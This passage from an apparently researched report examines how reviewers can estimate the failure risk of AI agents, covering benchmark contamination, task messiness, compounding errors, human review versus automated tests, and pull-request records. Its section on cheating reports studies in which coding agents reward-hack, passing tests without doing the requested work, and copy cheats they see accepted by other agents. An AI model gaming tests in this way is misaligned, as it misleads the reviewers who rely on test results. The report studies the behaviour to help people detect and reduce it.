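Comparing tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff removes some of these differences, because the tasks can come from the same source. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in four programming languages. The model's pass rate fell from 52.0% on tasks from before the cutoff to 32.8% on later ones in Java, and by about 14 points, to 21.6%, in Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the pass rate was low on both sets of tasks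 and did not fall. Harder problems should have lowered the scores in all four languages, so the pattern suggests that the model did better on the earlier Java and Scala tasks because they were more familiar, although scores that are already low have less room to fall.

The low scores in OCaml and Haskell also suggest that rare languages are riskier, but both require a different style of programming from Java, and that style may be harder for a model however many examples it has learned from. Agents can also do poorly in popular languages. In Deng and colleagues' tests, agents generally did well in Python and Go, but in JavaScript, one of the most widely used languages, success rates ranged from almost zero to over 30% depending on the model.

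Some comparisons show no drop. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models on competitive programming problems and found no sudden change in scores by year of release. But *Test of Time* (2025) shows that contamination can be present without a visible drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on contest problems published after their cutoffs. The drop disappeared when another model reworded all the problems without changing their solutions, so it probably had more to do with the wording of the older problems than with the difficulty of the newer ones.

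### The same task in disguise

Researchers can also change a known task so that the agent no longer recognises it. Chen and colleagues altered the SWE-bench Verified tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, the name `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Human reviewers checked a sample of each kind of change and confirmed that the task was still the same.

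With all four changes, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models. Renaming lowered them more than any other single change. Success rates held steady when the researchers disguised tasks created after the models' release. If the disguise had made the work harder, it should have lowered those scores too. This is the best evidence here that benchmark scores are higher because the tasks are familiar, rather than because they are easier.

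On the newer tasks, the agents took more steps when names were unfamiliar but succeeded about as often. On the older tasks, they spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the code. Unusual file names in private code may therefore make a run longer and more expensive without making its result much less reliable. However, three of the four models tested were small, cheap versions.

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects from less thorough changes. The researchers ran four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 20 times on the original code and 20 times on altered versions. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. A few tasks accounted for most of the drop. Some changes added unused code containing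 keywords from the bug report, which would make the bug harder for anyone to find, so added difficulty probably explains part of the drop.

Neither study changed how the software behaved. *StressWeb* (2026) changed how websites respond to an agent's actions, which makes it closer to the case of the shop with an unusual refund policy. These changes reduced agents' performance far more than disturbances to what they could see or to how reliably their actions worked. Some agents kept repeating actions that no longer worked. People would probably find such a site harder too, but the repetition suggests that the agents were relying on conventions they had learned elsewhere.

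### New problems that AI has solved

An agent can also succeed at something no one has done before. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Nobody had proved it, so Claude could not have memorised a proof. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

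*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) provides similar evidence from software. It tested agents on bugs in LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs a computer can run. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on bugs fixed after the models' release as on bugs fixed earlier. The newer bugs included few medium or hard cases, which may explain the result. And when experts reviewed the patches that had passed the tests, they judged all those from one of the two scaffolds invalid.

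Those two examples differ in the quality of the check. Lean rejects failed proofs, so a mathematician can discard any number of them. Suppose an agent gets a new kind of task right in 1% of attempts and keeps trying until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, everything the agent delivers will be right. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of what the agent delivers will be wrong. With the same check on a familiar task that the agent gets right 80% of the time, only about one in 400 delivered answers would be wrong.

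No program can check a reply to a regulator the way Lean checks a proof. The reviewer receives one letter, and no checker has rejected bad attempts before it reaches her. Success in mathematics shows that models can do original work, but it gives her little reason to lower her estimate of the failure rate for unfamiliar work that only a person can judge. Direct evidence about such work is scarce, since nearly all the comparisons above use code.

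### What a reviewer can observe

Reviewers can rarely see a model's training data, so they have to judge a task's novelty indirectly, most simply by comparing dates. If a task depends on a rule or software version that appeared after the model's cutoff, the agent can't know about it unless it looks it up or someone supplies it. The date of the task itself is less informative, because new work often reuses old material, so a recent task isn't necessarily novel. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three older models on 580 code repositories created after their reported cutoffs and found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model. About 29 of the 580 would cross its statistical threshold by chance, so the true number is probably lower.

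It is also easy to check whether the material is public. Private code is unlikely to be in the training data, but it may closely follow a popular framework, and public code may have had little influence on the model. It is unclear whether popularity is a better guide. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, used GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as a rough measure of how strongly a model might have memorised a repository. It found almost no correlation between stars and the benefit of one method, but every repository in the study was popular, so the result may not apply to obscure ones.

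A reviewer could ask the model what it remembers about a task, but a correct answer may be a good guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models correctly named file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. A reviewer could also look for copied text. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' code with the original solutions and found no sign of word-for-word recall, but this kind of test cannot rule out subtler forms of memory.

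Closeness to earlier tasks is a more promising predictor if "close" means nearly the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that pose the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, so an agent may do well on familiar tasks partly because they are easy. Standard methods for removing benchmark material from training data missed nearly all the duplicates.

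The researchers then trained small models on reworded problems from one half of a reasoning benchmark. At a realistic rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, and in a separate test, training on similar texts that posed different problems barely helped. An agent's past success with refund code is therefore weak evidence about a new task that has only the topic of refunds in common. Text-similarity software can suggest matching tasks, but someone still has to check that the tasks need the same solution. Even then, the reviewer can compare a task only with public material and her own records, not with the rest of the training data.

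The remaining option is to measure how probable the task's text is under a language model. This requires an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, because it reveals the probability of each next word. Unusual text should get lower probabilities, but so would an invoice full of random reference numbers, even if the task was routine. A plainly worded request could get high probabilities and still depend on a rule the agent has never seen. The downloaded model's training data may also differ from the agent's. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) reports results for a related measure, the model's uncertainty about each next word in a written analysis of the task. Its rank correlation with difficulty was only 0.19 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.14 on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

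## Which features of the tools, the environment and the instructions raise the risk?

Two tasks that would take a person equally long and look equally familiar can differ in risk because of their setting. For example, an agent may have clear instructions and a spare copy of the refund code, or it may have a vague request and work on the live system while five other agents edit the same files. In the most useful experiments, researchers change one such feature and keep the task the same. They have found large effects from the wording of instructions and from what an agent can see of the tests or of other agents' work, though mostly on how often agents cheat. There is much less evidence on the number of tools and files and the amount of context.

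### Tools, files and context

An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, so it is more likely to pick the wrong one when there are many tools or their descriptions are similar. For example, an agent with access to both a live payment system and a test copy might send real money while testing its refund code. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list wrong tool choice among the ways an agent can fail even when its individual outputs look plausible, but they do not estimate how much risk each extra tool adds.

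Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs from METR's suite and attributed 4 of 31 failures by GPT-4 and 6 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, to poor planning or tool choice. Those agents worked mainly through Python and a command line, so the counts are weak evidence about an agent with fifty specialised tools. A company could compare the same agent with five tools and with fifty, but it would need roughly 300 independent runs of each version to reliably detect a rise in failures from 20% to 30%.

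When a task touches several files or systems, there are more places the agent can overlook and more working parts it can break. Such a task also tends to take a person longer, so an estimate based on task length already includes some of this risk. Errors can also be harder to trace when more systems are involved. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

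Long context can cause errors because scaffolds often compress older material to make room, and irrelevant text may distract the agent. Mahmud and colleagues tested agents with some irrelevant code added, but they also made other changes, and success fell only modestly. The amount of text probably matters less than whether it guides the agent correctly.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues supports that view. They modified a task in which the agent searches a set of documents for one fact. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the file was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.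 This was one task with about a hundred runs, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, a slightly wrong detail in the instructions may do more harm than no detail, and a change that makes work harder for people does not always make it harder for an agent.

### Changing and faulty surroundings

An agent plans from what it has already seen, so its plan can go out of date if a colleague edits a file or a supplier changes its invoice format during the run. A faulty interface can also leave the agent unsure whether an action worked. If a payment system times out during a refund, for example, trying again could pay the customer twice.

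Lasting changes seem to raise the risk more than temporary faults do, as in the *StressWeb* experiments on websites. A Princeton study of agent reliability similarly found that agents cope better with tool faults than with reworded instructions. This may be because a fault often produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try something else, while a changed rule can produce output that looks normal.

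Kwa and colleagues combined many features of this kind into METR's messiness score. Two contractors and a researcher marked whether each of 16 factors was present in each of METR's tasks, except the very short ones. A task's score is the number of factors present.

| What the factors concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Environment | It changes on its own; the agent can't easily tell which effects it caused; a one-time resource is limited; the starting state is hard to restore; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely; several processes need coordinating in real time; an opponent exploits weak play |
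| Goal and checking | The scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must serve an unstated purpose; the agent has no ready way to check its answer; scoring is not fully automatic |
| Other demands | The agent must seek out information; the task has an unusual constraint; the task comes from real life; the agent must modify itself or build its own tools; the agent must improve its general abilities |

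For tasks of a given length, each extra messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8.1%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. The paper defines the difference between actual and expected success in two ways, so the 8.1% could be a proportion of the expected success rate or a number of percentage points. The agent in the earlier example fails about 28% of two-hour tasks. With three more factors than average, it would fail about 45% of them under the first definition and 52% under the second.

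Either figure is only a rough guide to a current agent. METR's researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warned that adjustments based on the score may work less well for much later models. The score also weights every factor equally, although an irreversible payment matters more than an unusual file format. Still, the scores suggest that benchmark results may be too optimistic for ordinary work. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 factors and none had more than eight, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would involve nine to 15.

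### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of a correct result. That chance is about 90% at 99.9% accuracy per step and less than 1% at 95%. This is Ord's half-life model with steps in place of minutes. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct result halves every 69 steps.

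The calculation overstates the risk if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes half of them before they do any harm will succeed about 61% of the time, and one that fixes nine in ten will succeed about 90% of the time. Agents seem to have become better at recovering. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. These are shares of failed runs rather than recovery rates, and o1 failed on harder tasks. In half of its failed runs, o1 gave up early with a nonsensical or unchecked answer.

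An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. It can find a typing error in code when the program crashes, but it gets no such signal when it cites the wrong rule in a letter to a regulator. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each query was costly. The number of steps at which a mistake would go unnoticed is therefore probably a better guide to risk than the total number of steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it catches none of its mistakes, it will fail about 63% of the time. If mistakes would go unnoticed at only 20 of the steps, and it catches every mistake at the others, it will fail about 18% of the time.

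Mistakes also tend to be concentrated in some runs. If an agent makes no mistakes on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, it averages one mistake per run, the same as an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong on every task. But it completes 57% of tasks without a mistake, rather than 37%, because its mistakes fall in fewer runs. In METR's repeated runs, agents mostly succeeded every time or failed every time at a given task, which suggests that real failures are concentrated in a similar way.

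Backup checks are less valuable when agents tend to miss the same errors. If three agents each miss an error 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail.

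Few people could guess an agent's accuracy per step closely enough to use the formula. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.5% cuts the failure rate over 100 steps from 63% to 39%. Counting failures over whole runs avoids the need to guess, and the resulting rate already reflects recovery from errors and correlation between them.

### Unclear and incomplete instructions

An agent that lacks a fact has to find it, ask for it or guess. If the request to change the refund code doesn't mention the fee for opened goods, even a perfect programmer might leave the fee out. Suppose a request has two reasonable meanings, and the agent picks the intended one 70% of the time and then does the work correctly 90% of the time. It will deliver the wrong thing 37% of the time. Eliminating programming errors would only reduce that to 30%, but asking the requester one question could reduce it to 10%.

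Better models resolve some ambiguities with common sense. One of METR's tasks asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older buildings. Common sense doesn't help with a fact that only the company knows, or with the outdated documents and incomplete requests that the FRC lists as input risks.

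Agents do not always look up the facts they need, even when those facts are easy to find. Kwa and colleagues found that in another METR task, where the instructions pointed to a file documenting an interface, agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting an error. They often succeeded eventually because the interface rejected wrong guesses. A spreadsheet would not show an error if an agent guessed the wrong exchange rate.

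Benchmarks measure the risk from unclear instructions inaccurately. OpenAI explained in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that people wrote the original bug reports for other people and often settled the details in long exchanges afterwards. An agent that gets only the report may fail because it lacks those details. At work it might be able to ask for them, so a benchmark could overstate the risk. It could also understate the risk, because someone has usually removed unclear tasks or added missing details. Before handing over a task, a reviewer can ask a colleague who doesn't know the background to explain what the finished work should do. If the colleague has to guess, the agent probably will too.

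### Work that no program can grade

Agents look less reliable when people judge their work as a whole than when tests score it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 runs, each from a different task. Four of them had passed the tests, but METR judged that none of the 15 had produced code that was ready to use without further work.

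Most of the problems in the four passing runs were not material errors. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing the problems would take 26 minutes per run. Only one run got the core function wrong, which would matter much more to a customer waiting for a refund than missing tests or poor documentation.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes by five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated grader. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the grader. The models' success rates were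 about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the grader.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from untidiness to changes that broke something else or did not fix the bug. With the newer Anthropic models, more of the objections were about quality alone. Unlike human developers, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The rejection rate is therefore higher than the rate of material error, but the rate of failed tests is lower, because some code that passed did not work.

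Both studies grade the same work in two ways, so they show how much automated tests miss, but not whether agents produce worse work when no such test exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that agents do, and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with an easily verified result and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' papers.

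One explanation is how companies train models. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

There is good evidence for a gap, including METR's finding that its staff considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, though its size matters more than its trend to someone reviewing an agent's work now. In METR's 2026 study, success under human review rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than success on the tests, but this difference was only marginally significant and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that had led the field when released. Kwa and colleagues found that success on tasks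 of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and cleaner tasks. Neither dataset includes a model from 2026.

### Features that invite cheating

Reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, is the closest match to the audit factor for bias and fraud. It is especially dangerous for a reviewer because the work passes the tests she might rely on.

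In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when they cannot pass honestly. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions, and told agents to follow the descriptions. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of multi-file tasks, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of single-file problems.

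The number of files may not be the cause, since the tasks and scaffolds also differed. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of even the simple, single-file problems when the tests contradicted one another and the instructions were looser. Stricter instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, reduced that to 1%. They also reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. They helped much less on the multi-file tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

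Zhong and colleagues also varied what agents could do and see on the multi-file tasks:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and prevented some of the cheating.
- Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.
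- Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates apply only to impossible tasks, so a reviewer also needs to know how common such tasks are. If 100 of 1,000 coding tasks had tests that contradicted the request, an agent that cheated on 54% of those 100 would deliver 54 pieces of work that passed the tests but did not do what the request asked. Rerunning the tests would not catch them. If the agent could ask for help and cheated on 9%, it would deliver nine such pieces.

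Agents are also more likely to cheat if they have seen others do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against cheating to pass that test. It could follow the rule by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

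When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not get it. People who delegate work could easily write that sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

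Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and more than tripled gpt-5.6-terra's, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

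Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the rate of copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. An accepted cheat seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejection seems to remove only the permission. Removing rejected work from a shared folder would therefore be safer than labeling it and leaving it there.

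Whether agents cheated depended more on what other agents had done than on how many there were. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of the 159 in teams of 256 did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest teammate that the test was faulty reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

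Cheating could also carry over to the next task. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new conversation for each task may remove most of the added risk.

These experiments show that the same model, with the same rule against cheating, can go from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what it reads. A failure rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for agents that share their work. But all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results can't show how often cheating starts in a real company, or whether an agent that reconciles invoices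 would copy another agent's shortcut.

### Direction and strength of the evidence

| Feature | Likely effect on risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many tools, or similar ones | Higher | Weak; a plausible mechanism without a measured effect |
| Many dependent steps | Higher, but usually less than multiplying step errors implies | Moderate |
| More context | Unclear; misleading details probably raise it | Weak |
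| More files or systems | Higher, partly because the task is longer | Weak |
| Interfaces whose behaviour has changed | Higher | Moderate; experiments on websites |
| Temporary tool faults | Somewhat higher | Moderate |
| Missing or ambiguous instructions | Higher | Moderate; few experiments change only this |
| No mechanical test of success | Higher than test scores suggest | Strong for code, weaker for other work |
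| Visible tests that conflict with the request | More cheating | Strong for code |
| No way to stop and ask for help | More cheating in some models | Strong for two OpenAI models |
| Other agents' accepted cheats in view | Much more cheating in most models | Strong for one kind of coding task |

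## What do past results on similar tasks tell a reviewer?

If an agent has done similar work before, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is the share of those tasks that went wrong, called the base rate. The base rate includes the effects of task length, instructions and tools, so a reviewer doesn't have to measure them separately. But most records are short, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

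### What a short record can show

Even if careful checks find no material error in 30 batches of invoices that an agent has reconciled, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer, 10%. The reviewer would need 59 tasks without a failure to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

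Now suppose the agent failed three tasks out of 50, a raw rate of 6%. A common Bayesian method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any results come in. The estimate is then (failures + 1) / (tasks + 2), or 4/52, which is about 7.7%. The 95% interval runs from 2.2% to 16.2%, so in a queue of twenty such tasks, the expected number of failures could range from less than one to about three.

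The interval taught in most introductory textbooks works badly here. For three failures in 50 it runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, and for no failures in 30 it runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on small samples and found that only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the textbook formula, contained the true rate as often as they should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for samples of 15 to 100, while intervals from simple bootstrapping, which resamples the same results many times, contained it only 69% of the time with 15 cases and 80% with 30. For three failures in 50, the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2%, almost the same as the Bayesian one.

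All these methods assume that the past tasks are independent of each other and similar to the next one. A reviewer learns much less from 30 runs of one task than from 30 different tasks, because repeated runs usually give the same result. If her record includes only the tasks she thought risky enough to check, she will probably overestimate the rate of serious errors in the rest.

### Choosing which tasks to count

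A reference class is the set of past tasks that a reviewer treats as similar to the new one. For a new change to the refund code, it could be everything the agent has done or only its earlier changes to that code. The broad class mixes easy and hard work, while the narrow one may contain only a few tasks.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves the failure rate for the narrow class towards the rate for the broad one, and moves it further when the narrow class has fewer cases. One simple version is

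estimate = (f + m × r) / (n + m)

where f is the number of failures among the n tasks in the narrow class, r is the failure rate in the broad class, and m sets how many tasks' worth of weight the broad class gets. The table applies it to an invented record of 200 tasks with 20 failures, using an m of 20.

| Kind of task | Failures | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund code | 2 of 5 | 40% | 16% |
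| Replies to regulators | 0 of 4 | 0% | 8% |
| Invoice reconciliation | 3 of 50 | 6% | 7% |
| Everything else | 15 of 141 | 11% | 11% |

Pooling changes the estimates for refund code and letters a lot, because four or five cases are weak evidence. The invoice record is long enough that the estimate for invoices depends mostly on it.

The right m depends on how much the true failure rates differ between kinds of task. An m of 20 is suitable if the standard deviation of those rates is about 6.5 percentage points. If it is about 12 points, m should be about 5, which raises the estimate for refund code to 25%. Statistical software can estimate the standard deviation from the record, but not very precisely with only four kinds of task.

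### Acceptance rates for agents' code

Most field data on agents comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The project's maintainers either merge a request into the code or close it.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, including 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counted only pull requests that maintainers had already decided on, and reported a merge rate of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people.

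Microsoft reported that GitHub's Copilot coding agent made 878 pull requests to the project behind .NET, Microsoft's software platform, between May 2025 and March 2026. Maintainers merged 67.9% of those they decided on. The rate was 84.7% for removing old code, 69.4% for bug fixes and 54.5% for performance work, which did poorly in both datasets.

Larger changes do worse, but size is a weak predictor. The effect sizes that Ehsani and colleagues report imply an AUROC of about 0.59 for the number of changed lines and 0.62 for the number of failed automated checks. In Microsoft's project, the merge rate fell from 80% for changes of 1 to 10 lines to 64% for changes of 101 to 500 lines, then rose to 72% for changes of more than 1,000 lines. Microsoft suggests that the largest changes were often carefully scoped mechanical tasks.

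The evidence is mixed on whether the kind of task matters more than the choice of agent, so a reviewer has good reason to record both. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a gap of 29 percentage points between the best and worst kinds of task, and concluded that this was much larger than the differences between agents within most kinds. But in the data from Ehsani and colleagues, maintainers merged 82% of bug fixes by OpenAI's Codex and only 42% of those by Copilot.

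The project can matter as much as either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) studied Python projects in which maintainers merged about 90% of Codex's pull requests and fewer than 80% of Claude Code's. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each project its own baseline, a form of partial pooling. It estimated that a typical project merges 73.5% of Codex's pull requests and 84.3% of Claude Code's, although this difference could be due to chance. A few busy projects that accept nearly everything from Codex could explain the reversal.

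Dividing a record too finely brings back the problem of small samples. In one part of Microsoft's code, the agent's merge rate was 90%, but it had made only ten requests. The 95% Wilson interval for its rejection rate runs from 2% to 40%.

### Why acceptance is not correctness

Maintainers reject many pull requests for reasons other than errors. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as duplicating someone else's work, and the rest had no visible explanation. The sample came from a larger dataset in which maintainers had rejected 37% of requests, so clear failures made up about 13% of all requests, or 25% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure.

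Accepted requests can also contain errors that people fixed before merging them. In Microsoft's project, people added their own changes to 52% of the requests that they merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 requests made with Claude Code, but merged only 54.9% of those without modification, or 46% of all the requests. Many of the modifications were probably minor, so neither the 16% of requests that weren't accepted nor the 54% that were either not accepted or modified is a good estimate of the rate of material error. To estimate inherent risk, a reviewer has to record whether the work contained a material error when the agent delivered it.

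Some errors get through review. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs the tests did not cover. Performance claims are unusually hard to check by reading code, so these proportions may not apply to other work.

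The same study suggests that maintainers rely heavily on an agent's reputation. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's track record in a project improved, but the researchers detected no difference between accepted and rejected changes in their tests or reported measurements. If past acceptance makes maintainers less critical, a high acceptance rate can partly sustain itself.

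Later repairs are a better sign of error, though an incomplete one. Reverts, where maintainers undo a whole change, are rare. Microsoft counted three among 535 merged agent requests, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% for all other requests. Follow-up fixes are more common. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent requests needed a fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high as for people's requests in the same projects, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The researchers treat their rates as minimums because they missed slower fixes and fixes made in other files.

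*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects until May 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines people wrote. Agents' code needed more rework relative to people's code in projects that merged more changes without review.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* instead found that agents introduced bugs at similar or slightly lower rates than people, based on 2,275 merged requests from each group. It identified bug fixes by keywords such as "fix" and automatically traced them back to earlier changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also began with an automatic search, but when they checked the matches, only about a tenth of those for agents' requests, and a twentieth of those for people's, were fixes for the earlier change. False matches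 could therefore hide a real difference, but they probably don't fully explain the conflicting results, because agents had higher odds than people even among their unchecked matches. The choice of projects may also matter.

A reviewer can correct her own record for missed errors if she knows what share of errors her checks catch. If they catch half, 30 tasks with no recorded failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%, compared with 9.5% if they catch every error. She can estimate the share her checks catch by rechecking a random sample of accepted work more thoroughly. Suppose she recorded three failures in 50 tasks, rechecks ten of the 47 she accepted and finds one more. That suggests she missed about five errors in total and that the failure rate is about 15%, although one extra error is weak evidence.

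### Past errors in audits

Auditors also use past errors to judge risk, and there is some evidence that past errors predict later ones. That evidence is about people and company accounts, so it can only suggest what to look for in an agent's record.

In Taiwan, companies disclose which partner led their audit. When some of a partner's clients misstated their accounts one year, the partner's clients with no misstatements in the previous three years were more likely to have one the next year. The link was weaker when the partner was more experienced or a better second partner reviewed the audit. This supports pooling an agent's results across types of task. Its failures on contract summaries may help estimate its risk of error on letters, even if none of its few letters has gone wrong.

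Past results can also leave out errors that nobody detected. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* notes that studies of accounting errors have mainly used errors that auditors detected and recorded. The kinds of errors that auditors tend to miss will therefore look rarer than they are.

*On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* points out that a common measure of whether a company misstated its accounts the year before does not separate detected misstatements from those still hidden. The two can have different consequences, because people react once they learn of an error. Similarly, an agent that used last year's exchange rates will probably do so again if nobody noticed. If a reviewer found the error and corrected the agent's instructions, that failure should count for less in future estimates.

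### In-house records and public benchmarks

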